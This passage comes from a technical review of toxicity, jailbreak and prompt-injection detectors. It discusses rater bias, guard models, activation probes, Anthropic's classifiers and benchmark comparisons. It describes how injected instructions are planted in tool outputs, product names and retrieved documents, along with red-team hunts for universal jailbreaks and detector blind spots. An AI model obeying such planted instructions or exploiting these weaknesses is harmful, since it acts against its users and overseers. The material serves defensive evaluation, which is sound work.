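All these scores depend on people's labels, and people disagree more about what counts as toxic than about what counts as a phone number. Padhi and colleagues had three labels per example and combined them in two ways. Under the strict rule, a prompt was unsafe if at least two people labelled it unsafe, while under the relaxed rule one was enough, so a prompt that only one person labelled unsafe could end up in either category.

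Other projects use different thresholds. In Civil Comments, a large archive of comments on news sites, researchers commonly count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters object, which for most comments means two out of four. Wróbel and colleagues required 60% when they tested their Polish model, so a comment with two objections out of four would have counted as safe. Hate had the lowest F1 of any category for both sizes of their model (0.63 and 0.67, against about 0.88 for self-harm), which they attribute partly to how subjective judgements of hate are.

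Training on the share of votes keeps some of this information, and the developer can decide later how much agreement to require. But the share doesn't show who objected. Suppose eight people rate a remark about a religious minority, and only the two raters from that minority find it abusive. The share is 25%, the same as if any other two raters had objected. Hartmann and colleagues argue that developers should record systematic differences between groups of raters instead of averaging them away. They acknowledge that developers would then have to collect personal data about raters.

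Language models used in place of human raters can mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared several models with the human raters of 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used "you" or similar words four or more times. The corresponding rates for a single human rater, judged against the majority of the others, were 6% and 10%. For example, Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you".

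All seven language models tested had this bias to some degree. It could matter for a document store full of customer emails, where people address each other in almost every sentence. It may matter less for answers, because Yue and Vance did not find the bias in Haiku's labels for conversations between people and chatbots. They asked general models for ratings, so specialised guard models may behave differently.

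### Dialect, identity and language

If raters tend to call a way of speaking toxic, a classifier trained on their labels learns to do the same. In 2019, Sap and colleagues examined several large hate-speech detection datasets and found that features of African-American English were strongly associated with the toxic label. Models trained on such data learned the association and applied it to harmless text. Jigsaw had found a related fault in its early tests, in which sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores just for naming an identity. It published the results and organised a public competition to reduce the problem.

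A more recent test suggests that the dialect problem persists, at least in one older model. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a model from Unitary, the makers of Detoxify, on 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The tweets in African-American English had an average toxicity score of 0.279, nearly 1.9 times the average of 0.148 for those in standard American English. The model also flagged more of them at almost every threshold.

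The design cannot show how much of this gap is error. Another model assigned the tweets to dialects, and Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 were harmless, although some surely contained real insults. The tweets also differed in subject. The median score for African-American English was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced most of the difference in the averages. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether those tweets were abusive.

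Comparing two sentences that differ in a single word shows how that word affects a detector's score, but only in those sentences. In Ghimire's example, a man points a gun at a lady. The model scores the sentence 0.68 when it calls him Christian and 0.90 when it calls him Muslim, so an application with a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second version. A developer can test any detector with such pairs in an afternoon, for instance "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying".

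Similar gaps appear between languages. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara et al., 2025) found that Perspective gives German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A common workaround is to translate everything into English first, but Dan and colleagues warn that translation software can remove or add toxicity.

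Some researchers argue that this kind of bias comes from poor labels and missing context, and that better data can remove much of it. Hartmann and colleagues propose giving detectors information about who is speaking, whom the message addresses and what came before it. A word that a group has reclaimed is often harmless when a member uses it but insulting when an outsider does, and no classifier can distinguish the two cases from the word alone. They also want developers to publish who the raters were and what instructions they received, because otherwise nobody outside the company can find out why a detector is unfair to a dialect.

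The argument is sound within its limits, but adding context does not automatically help. Yue and Vance had Haiku label replies with and without the comment each one responded to. Without that comment, Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 1.29 percentage points with each step down a thread, a rise that the human labels did not show. With it, the false rise grew to 1.59 points per step. Raters who saw the earlier comment found a stronger link between toxic comments and toxic replies than raters who did not, but for every language model the link was weaker with context than without. Adding context therefore calls for new human labels made with the same context, and for a new test of the detector against them.

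A company assistant that gives its toxicity detector each speaker's ethnicity or religion, in order to treat people more fairly, also creates a privacy problem because it builds a new collection of sensitive data. For most applications it is more realistic to test the detector on harmless texts in the dialects that users write, compare the false-positive rates between dialects, and send doubtful cases to a person instead of blocking them.

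### The end of Perspective

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, falling demand for a separate toxicity tool and the company's move to new challenges. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service.

Without Perspective, researchers lose a common measure of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that had used it: 83 compared it with other systems, 50 used it to study online discussions, 29 to filter training data for language models and 61 to evaluate such models. In some cases, researchers used it both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the model. If Perspective wrongly scored a dialect as toxic, the filter removed text in that dialect from the training data, and an evaluation based on the same scores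 could not reveal the loss.

Comparisons between Perspective scores from different dates were already unreliable before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. A language model could look safer than an earlier one only because it was tested later. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known test set, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic texts by 49%. Rescoring another benchmark also changed its ranking of 37 language models.

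Until Perspective closes, a researcher who suspects such an effect can rescore the old and new texts on the same day. From January 2027 that will be impossible, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to reproduce benchmarks based on Perspective. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, without the texts. A new detector can be compared with Perspective on those texts, but nobody can use the archive to find out how Perspective would have scored later texts.

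Hartmann and colleagues wrote their paper to argue for public measurement tools, and they acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Rival commercial services may be worse. They also report that Perspective detected hate speech in real posts better than academic models did, although all of them did badly.

A company that uses Perspective has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it flags 2% of retrieved passages with Perspective in December and 3% with Detoxify in January, the documents may have become more abusive, or the new detector may flag more. The company can see how much of the difference comes from the change of tool if it runs both detectors on the same December passages before Perspective closes. It should save the date and threshold with the scores, and a sample with human labels would let it compare later detectors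 too.

### A court record that quotes abuse

Suppose a law firm's AI assistant searches employment tribunal decisions, and a paralegal asks it what messages a manager sent to an employee. It retrieves the right passage, in which the tribunal quotes the manager: "You are a worthless idiot and everyone here hates you." The message is abusive, but the tribunal quotes it as evidence, and the paralegal needs it.

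If the firm uses Perspective to check retrieved passages, the result may depend on where the quotation falls. Perspective never scores the insult if 600 characters about the parties and the hearing come before it, so the passage gets through. If the software splits the document slightly differently, the same insult comes near the beginning and may push the score above the threshold. The firm could avoid the length limit by checking each sentence separately, but the detector would then often score the manager's words without "the tribunal found that he wrote", the context that makes them harmless.

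If the application drops the flagged passage, the model answers from the remaining ones, and the paralegal may read that the tribunal mentioned no particular messages. If the application masks the insult instead, she learns that there was one but not its wording, which may have decided the case. A passage filter makes more sense for a store of forum posts, where users are seldom looking for the abuse and the model might repeat it.

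A guard model can take into account that an insult is quoted, but the usual input format is poorly suited to retrieved documents. Granite Guardian's harm check judges a message from the user or the assistant. If the developer enters the tribunal's text as the user's message, the guard may treat the manager's insult as the paralegal's own. A policy for retrieved passages would have to specify that the text is a stored document and that abuse quoted to report or condemn it is acceptable.

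An answer check leaves the record in place and screens the answer the paralegal would read. "The manager sent her two insulting messages" should pass almost any detector. An answer that quotes the insult in full may fail with Detoxify, which reacts to abusive words whatever the writer's purpose. A guard model given the question, the answer and a policy with an exception for quotations is more likely to pass it, although adding the retrieved passage as evidence can change the result. If the check wrongly blocks an answer, the paralegal at least sees a refusal and can open the record herself.

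An exception for quotations also creates a loophole. Someone who wants the assistant to produce abuse could ask for it as a tribunal's quotation, and the model might invent one. Ordinary software can prevent most such cases by checking that the quoted words appear in the retrieved record.

Published tests of this exact case are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns counterspeech, in which people answer abuse and sometimes repeat it. Hartmann and colleagues cite work in which classifiers labelled such replies as hateful. The firm would need to test its detectors on its own records, with some passages that quote abuse and some answers in which the model itself is abusive.

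The same tribunal decision might explain in calm, formal language how the manager hid payments from the auditors. Both toxicity checks would pass this text. A guard model for harmful content might block it as advice on fraud, even though the decision is public and the paralegal has good reason to read it. The firm's policy would have to distinguish a description of fraud from instructions for committing it, although the two can be nearly identical in a detailed judgment.

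## How detectors for jailbreaks and injected instructions are built

A jailbreak detector checks a user's message for attempts to obtain output that the application's rules forbid. Most of the evidence is in the message, but the verdict also depends on the rules. A request for a vivid murder scene may break the rules of a homework helper for children, but it is an ordinary request in a tool for novelists. A detector for injected instructions instead checks whether a retrieved passage contains instructions for the assistant to do something the user did not ask for.

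A detector that reads only a retrieved passage cannot tell whether the assistant should act on an instruction in it, because that depends on what the user asked for. Suppose a company assistant that can search manuals and run maintenance commands retrieves a passage that says, "If the print queue stays blocked, restart the server." If a technician has asked how to clear the queue, the assistant should pass on this advice. If she has told it to follow the manual and fix the queue, it should restart the server. If she only wants to know which printers the manual covers, a restart would be an unrequested action that could cut off the whole office.

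The request alone also doesn't show whether a passage is an attack, because a saboteur could plant the same words for the assistant that the manual's author wrote for technicians. Most detectors therefore check whether the passage looks like text written to steer a language model, which is easier to determine.

### Small encoders

An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once and represents each token using the words on both sides of it. Developers add an output layer that converts the encoder's output into one score, then fine-tune the model on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Li and colleagues' PIGuard are built this way. Liu (2026) reports in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that PIGuard has 184 million parameters and the two Prompt Guard 2 models have 71 million and 279 million.

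Detectors usually receive the text alone, without the user's request. The fifteen that Liu tested have input limits of between 512 and 2,048 tokens. For many of them, the software cuts off anything beyond the limit, so the detector never receives an instruction near the end of a long passage. Prompt Guard's documentation says to split long texts into segments of 512 tokens, and Liu used the highest score of any segment. Splitting the text covers all of it but raises more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless document of ten segments with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

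Encoders take little compute to run, and the fast detector by Minko and colleagues is an encoder of similar size. But a single score doesn't show why a text was flagged or where the suspicious words are.

These models often wrongly flag harmless text in an unfamiliar format. Liu gave PIGuard the output of a simulated banking tool, a short record with the message "Password updated." PIGuard scored it 1.00, the highest possible score, although it contains no instruction. Some newer encoders let the developer mark what kind of text the input is. One of them, Sheltron, wrongly flagged 85.6% of harmless customer-service records when the marker was "other" and 4.4% when it correctly identified the text as a tool's output.

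Encoders trained on attacks are also poor at detecting harmful content. Minko and colleagues measured an average F1 of 35.7% for Prompt Guard 2 on general tests of harmful content, compared with 80.9% for the guard model WildGuard. On a set of seriously harmful requests, Prompt Guard 2 scored 16.4%. This is probably because it was trained to recognise attempts to manipulate the model, and a plain request for dangerous help doesn't contain one.

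### General guard models

Guard models need more compute than small encoders, but they learn from examples of many kinds of harm, so they can catch a plain request for something dangerous. However, they are unlikely to flag a harmless injected instruction, such as one to answer in French.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trace several errors of guard models to the way developers train them. Training rewards a model for predicting one word, the verdict, and the model can often do this from a few striking phrases while ignoring the rest of the text. To test whether guard models judge the answer when asked to, Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with both a safe question and an unsafe one. With the unsafe question, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 14 for Granite Guardian. It barely changed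 for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate input formats for questions and answers. An application that uses one of the affected models may block an appropriate refusal because the user's question was unsafe.

The alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, LLaDA-Guard, does not predict a verdict. It hides parts of the text and measures how well the model can reconstruct them if it assumes that the text is unsafe, and how well if it assumes that the text is safe. The score is

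*s* = log *p*(text | context, unsafe) − log *p*(text | context, safe),

and a positive score means "unsafe". If the two logarithms were −210 and −204, for example, the score would be −6 and the text would pass. Every hidden word contributes to the result, so a single alarming phrase should count for less.

LLaDA-Guard's average F1 on six test sets was 84.9%, only slightly above WildGuard's 84.8%. However, it correctly passed 88% of a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, while WildGuard passed 77%. By default it needs three random maskings for each of the two assumptions, so it takes six passes through an 8-billion-parameter model. Lek and colleagues also had the same model predict verdicts directly and found this less accurate, but they had trained the model for reconstruction, so the comparison favours their method.

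### Judges that also see the user's request

Liu tested two general-purpose language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as judges. Each received the user's request and one tool output, and answered whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. As with guard models, the score compares the model's values for "Yes" and "No". The judges had no special training on attacks, so a developer can change what they detect by editing the question.

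This design has the information needed in the printer example, but it requires one pass through a large model for every retrieved passage. Its results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Liu asked the judge about actions and told it not to flag ordinary requests between people. On BIPIA, a public test set that plants instructions in emails, tables and code, one of the judges detected 61% to 69% of the instructions in the code tasks but only 1% of those meant to change how the assistant answers the user's own question. An assistant that can only answer questions, not send money or run commands, is exposed mainly to manipulation of its answers, so its developer would need a different question. Liu did not try other wordings but expects a broader one to raise more false alarms.

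Simply adding the user's request to a small encoder's input does not give the same benefit. Sheltron has an input field that can hold the user's goal, although its documentation does not describe this use. When Liu filled in this field, the false-positive rate on harmless customer-service records rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. A detector can compare a passage with a request only if its training included such comparisons.

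### Classifiers that read the model's activations

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. They reflect much of what the model has worked out about the text so far, and the application has already paid for computing them. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that uses these numbers as its input. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built one for Anthropic's Claude models that computes

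*p*ₜ = σ(**w** · **h**ₜ + *b*)

at every token *t*. Here **h**ₜ contains the activations of all layers, **w** and *b* are learned weights, and σ converts the sum to a probability that the conversation is harmful.

The training labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may begin with the same friendly sentences as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores (the values before σ) over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They also weighted each position's error by e^*z*, where *z* is the averaged raw score at that position, divided by the sum of e^*z* over all positions.

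If three positions in a harmful conversation have averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4, the last gets 99.7% of the weight, so the probe is barely penalized for treating the harmless opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation with the same scores, the confident mistake at the end would get 99.7% of the weight, and training would correct it strongly. That suits an application that displays answers word by word, where a single false alarm cuts off everything that follows.

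A probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, their own probe was nearly as accurate as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

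A developer can build a probe only with access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out models over the internet seldom provide. A probe also works only on the model it was built for, because activations have different meanings in other models. The probe by Cunningham and colleagues detects harmful conversations, so it would miss an injected instruction that leads to a harmless but unwanted action. AlignSentinel, which Liu mentions, applies the idea to injection by using the model's attention (internal values for how strongly it draws on each token) to separate instructions that fit the user's task from those that do not.

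### How developers assemble training sets

The training set in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is typical of work on small encoders. Shire and Kim collected 18,363 attacks and 16,637 harmless prompts for training and testing. About half of the attacks came from three public datasets. The rest were variants that GPT-4o mini wrote from templates, mostly for types of attack with few public examples. The harmless prompts came mainly from four public collections of instructions and conversations, and GPT-4o mini reworded each one.

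Rewording a prompt creates many near-copies, so Shire and Kim put all variants of a prompt in the same data split to keep the detector from scoring well by memorizing near-copies of test prompts. Public attack datasets also overlap, and many detectors are released without their training data, so a developer often cannot check whether a good test score reflects memorization.

Liu searched PIGuard's public training data for texts from several benchmarks and found 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the InjecAgent collection, but only as short prompts. Liu then placed all 62 in product names within a shop's records and tested PIGuard on those records. It detected 52.1% of the records with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on an instruction evidently did not help PIGuard detect it in different surrounding text. By contrast, the training data also included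 1,116 full emails, tables and code answers from BIPIA, and PIGuard detected 95.1% of the unseen BIPIA attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The group of nine unseen instructions is small, but it is plausible that a developer screening passages from a document store should train the detector on whole passages with planted instructions, along with many harmless passages from the same kind of document. Even a long list of attack prompts typed by users is probably a weaker basis for training.

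### Trigger words and NotInject

Training adjusts a detector until its scores separate attacks from harmless text, and the detector can come to rely heavily on a few words. Suppose "ignore" appears in 400 of 1,000 attacks but in only 5 of 1,000 harmless prompts. If a rule flagged every text containing this word, 400 of the 405 flagged texts would be attacks. At a help desk, where people often ask "Can I ignore this warning?", nearly all the texts flagged by the same rule would be harmless. Training does little to discourage this shortcut because too few of the harmless examples contain the word.

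Shire and Kim tested this kind of over-blocking with 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects. A simple keyword matcher, which found only 3.5% of the attacks in their main test, flagged 23% of these harmless prompts, so security vocabulary alone explains a good part of the problem. The best of their trained detectors had an F1 of 0.988 in the main test but flagged 31% of the harmless prompts that came from public collections. Shire and Kim had picked those prompts for their subject matter, so the rate would be lower in an ordinary application.

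Raising the threshold would prevent few of these false positives. In one training run, 32% of all the harmless security prompts scored at least 0.9, 63% scored at most 0.1, and very few scored in between.

Li and colleagues, who built PIGuard, also blamed shortcuts based on single words. They proposed a change to training that works at the level of individual tokens, and they created NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts with one, two or three words that are common in attacks. Any detection on it is a false alarm. Lek and colleagues ran eight guard models on NotInject, with 113 prompts for each number of trigger words:

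| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite Guardian's false positives rise sixfold, but only from 2 prompts to 12. Its average confidence in these false alarms was between 61% and 71%, so a somewhat higher threshold would probably remove many of them. Lek and colleagues do not give the size of the Granite model in this test, which matters because the two sizes they tested on another set of harmless prompts had accuracies of 28% and 73%. ShieldGemma's perfect result is less impressive because two of its three sizes flag very little text at their default threshold, even when the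 text is harmful.

NotInject may understate the problem because its prompts are generated around chosen words. Shire and Kim report that its creators acknowledge that more varied, realistic prompts could cause more false alarms. PIGuard's mistake with the password message, which contains no suspicious vocabulary, suggests that NotInject also misses false alarms with other causes. When Liu removed the field names from similar records and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of recall, so a detector can evidently treat a record's layout as a sign of attack too.

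One remedy is to add harmless prompts with suspicious vocabulary to the training data. When Shire and Kim did this with prompts written for the purpose, false alarms nearly disappeared on test prompts of the same style but remained far above the 10% target on prompts from public collections. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o mini had reworded all the original harmless training prompts. Few harmless examples were therefore in people's own wording, and a detector could learn to treat such wording as slightly suspicious. Real harmless messages from the application's users would be a better source, if the developer is allowed to use them.

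### Training on text generated from written rules

Anthropic produced its training data differently. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of rules that describe forbidden subjects and related subjects that are allowed. Their classifiers cover information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Without the list of allowed subjects, the classifiers would learn to block whole fields of science.

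A language model without safety training then wrote questions on all the listed subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software discarded accidental refusals and produced more versions of the texts by translating them, rewording them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another program generated new jailbreak attempts. Sharma and colleagues also added harmless text from contractors, but no customer conversations. If the company changes a rule, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting for real attacks to accumulate.

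One classifier checks the user's message and another checks the answer as the model writes it. At each token, the answer classifier estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Its training minimises

loss = λ · *L*ₙₑₓₜ + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ).

*y* is the label of the complete answer, *p*ₜ is the estimate after token *t*, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. *L*ₙₑₓₜ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, which preserves the classifier's knowledge of language, and λ sets its weight.

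During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, they become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches actual use, where a threshold of 0.6 stops the display at the second token and a later, lower estimate cannot restart it.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version of its classifier. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten test questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report at first seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered.

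That early version was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The better-known figures come from a later version, which used smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons only. It blocked over 95% of 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the same assistant without classifiers. Refusals on 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was larger for harmless chemistry questions. Computation rose by 23.7%. Paid attackers did not test this version, so the strong result against people and the low refusal rate come from different versions.

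In the January 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the user's message, because an answer that looks innocent alone can be harmful as a reply to a particular question. They then reduced the computation in two steps. First, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a larger one. In the final system, the activation probe does the screening and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, a combination that works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

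| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but in their own comparison the previous generation refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Testing found 13 weaknesses in the previous generation and 2, 5 and 1 in its three successors, with between 198,000 and 695,000 queries per system. The drop in weaknesses after the previous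 generation is fairly convincing. With so few weaknesses, the differences among the successors could easily be chance, especially as the questions and rewards for attackers changed between tests.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the paid programme also failed to find one for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme succeeded with considerable effort and automated tools. All these figures come from Anthropic and apply to a narrow set of weapons-related subjects. A classifier enforcing a company's whole policy would receive borderline questions far more often, so a refusal rate of one in 2,000 would be much harder to reach.

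## How well jailbreak and injection detectors work

Developers often choose an injection detector by its score on a public benchmark. In October 2026, Liu tested whether those scores predict how well a detector works inside an agent, an application whose model can call tools, such as an email search, and read their output. Outsiders can write part of that output, as they can with a retrieved passage, so developers put a detector between the tool and the model. Liu compared fifteen detectors and two language-model judges on three benchmarks. A detector's recall on one benchmark poorly predicted its recall on another, but its false-positive rate was much more consistent.

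### Harmless and injected tool outputs

A fair test needs realistic tool outputs that are certain to be harmless. Liu got them from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, which includes the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and saved each output exactly as an agent would receive it. The simulated data contained no planted attacks, so all 339 outputs, from 97 tasks, were harmless.

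To get injected outputs, Liu placed attack texts in parts of the simulated data that an outsider could write, such as the description of a calendar event, and ran the same calls again. An output counted as injected if it differed from the same call's output in the clean run. Liu also tried the simpler method of searching the outputs for the attack text, but it labelled every output with one kind of attack as harmless, because AgentDojo breaks long texts into new lines when it formats an output. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

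The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Running the correct calls for its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so the 584 injected outputs are shop records with InjecAgent instructions added to the product names, a field that a seller on an online marketplace could edit.

Liu used 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected emails, tables and code answers from BIPIA, the third benchmark. Of the three, BIPIA has the texts most like those in a company's document store.

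### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

Applications check far more harmless texts than attacks, so a detector is of little use if it must flag many harmless texts to catch attacks. Liu therefore set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts in a benchmark and measured recall at that threshold. *PromptShield* (2025) had already argued for judging detectors this way. In its tests, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of injections while flagging about 3% of harmless inputs, which the paper described as more false alarms than any provider was likely to accept.

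The results depend heavily on the threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the injections in AgentDojo but flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Raising the threshold to limit false positives to 1% cut its recall to 2.1%. The recall of a widely used detector from the security company ProtectAI fell from 58.6% to 0.5%. Both detectors had an AUC above 0.8, but AUC also reflects performance at thresholds that would flag half of all harmless text. One of the judges had an AUC that was not much higher, 0.90, but caught 57.4% of the injections at the 1% limit.

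The table shows recall at that limit for six detectors. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs that each detector flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
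| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. A developer who relied on BIPIA would choose it over Horizon-Labs, which did far better on both agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Rankings also differ between those two benchmarks. Prismor did much better than Sheltron on AgentDojo but much worse on τ-bench.

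### How well one benchmark predicts another

Liu measured the agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, a statistic that has nothing to do with τ-bench. It compares detectors in pairs. Two benchmarks agree on a pair if the same detector does better on both. If they agree on *C* pairs and disagree on *D*, and there are no ties, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

A τ of 1 means that both benchmarks put the detectors in the same order, and 0 means that one order doesn't help predict the other. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. By the published recall figures, BIPIA and AgentDojo rank 53 pairs in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, so τ is 1/105, or 0.01. Using BIPIA to predict which of two detectors would catch more injections in AgentDojo is therefore about as accurate as guessing. AgentDojo and τ-bench agree on 67 pairs, which gives a τ of 0.28, but with so few detectors,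 chance could easily produce that value.

False-positive rates are much more predictable. Their rank correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench is 0.67 (Kendall's τ), and 83 of the 98 untied pairs of detectors rank in the same order on both. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs in one benchmark and 66.9% in the other, while the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.6% and none. This consistency does not extend to ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so testing it on emails would not have revealed the false positives on database records.

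Recall also depends on the goal of the injected instruction. PIGuard caught 93% of the BIPIA instructions that ask for an unrelated, harmless task, and the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, but none of the other detectors or judges that Liu compared by attack goal caught more than 20%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) disputes that all such misses are errors. Many of BIPIA's "attacks" ask for something like a book recommendation or a translation, and a guard model that gives them a low score is arguably right. That is fair for an application that mainly has to prevent data leaks and unwanted commands, but a user who asks for a summary of an email and gets a book recommendation has still received something a stranger chose. A low total on BIPIA therefore partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as an attack, and separate scores for each goal are more useful.

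### The effect of training data

Only two of the fifteen detectors come with enough published training data for an outsider to check it against the benchmarks. Liu searched PIGuard's training texts for the opening characters of BIPIA's attacks and harmless documents. BIPIA divides its attacks into training and test halves, and Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half.

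PIGuard's 95.1% recall in the table comes only from the test half. Its recall on both halves together was 97.9%, so memorised attacks explain very little of its lead. Liu instead attributes the score to the full BIPIA texts in the training data, which made the text around the attacks familiar.

Overlap in the harmless texts may also have helped. The search found 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean code texts in PIGuard's training data. If training taught the model to score those texts very low, fewer of them would raise false alarms, and a lower threshold, which catches more attacks, could still keep the false-positive rate at 1%.

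The other detector Liu could check was Horizon-Labs. Liu searched five public datasets used to train it and found no attacks from the three benchmarks or InjecAgent. The datasets do contain other instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, and Horizon-Labs had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs similar in form to those it was trained on.

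This conclusion fits the results for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs well, but those for Sheltron and Prompt Guard 2 less well. Sheltron's makers also trained it on inputs from agents, but it caught only 20.1% of the injections in AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, yet the larger model caught 69.4%. AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, much like a user's prompt. Liu gives this as the reason for Prismor's good score there, and it could also explain Prompt Guard 2's. The wording of the attack therefore seems to matter as well as the text around it. The search could find only exact copies, and the training data of the other thirteen detectors is largely unknown.

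In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) had better control over the training data because he trained the classifiers himself. They were linear probes, trained and tested on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 jailbreaks, injected instructions, harmful requests and harmless texts. For one language model, the AUC was 0.996 when each dataset supplied both training and test examples. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the others. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

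The likely reason is that six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A classifier that recognises the style of a harmless email collection can label every text from it correctly without learning anything about attacks. The datasets differ enough that another classifier identified the source of a text with 96.6% accuracy. But accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless text.

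*Confidently Wrong* describes an extreme case, in which a detector trained on prompts typed by users had learned to recognise unfamiliar text. It flagged nearly every document from a new source, whether or not the document contained an injection.

### Limits of the comparison

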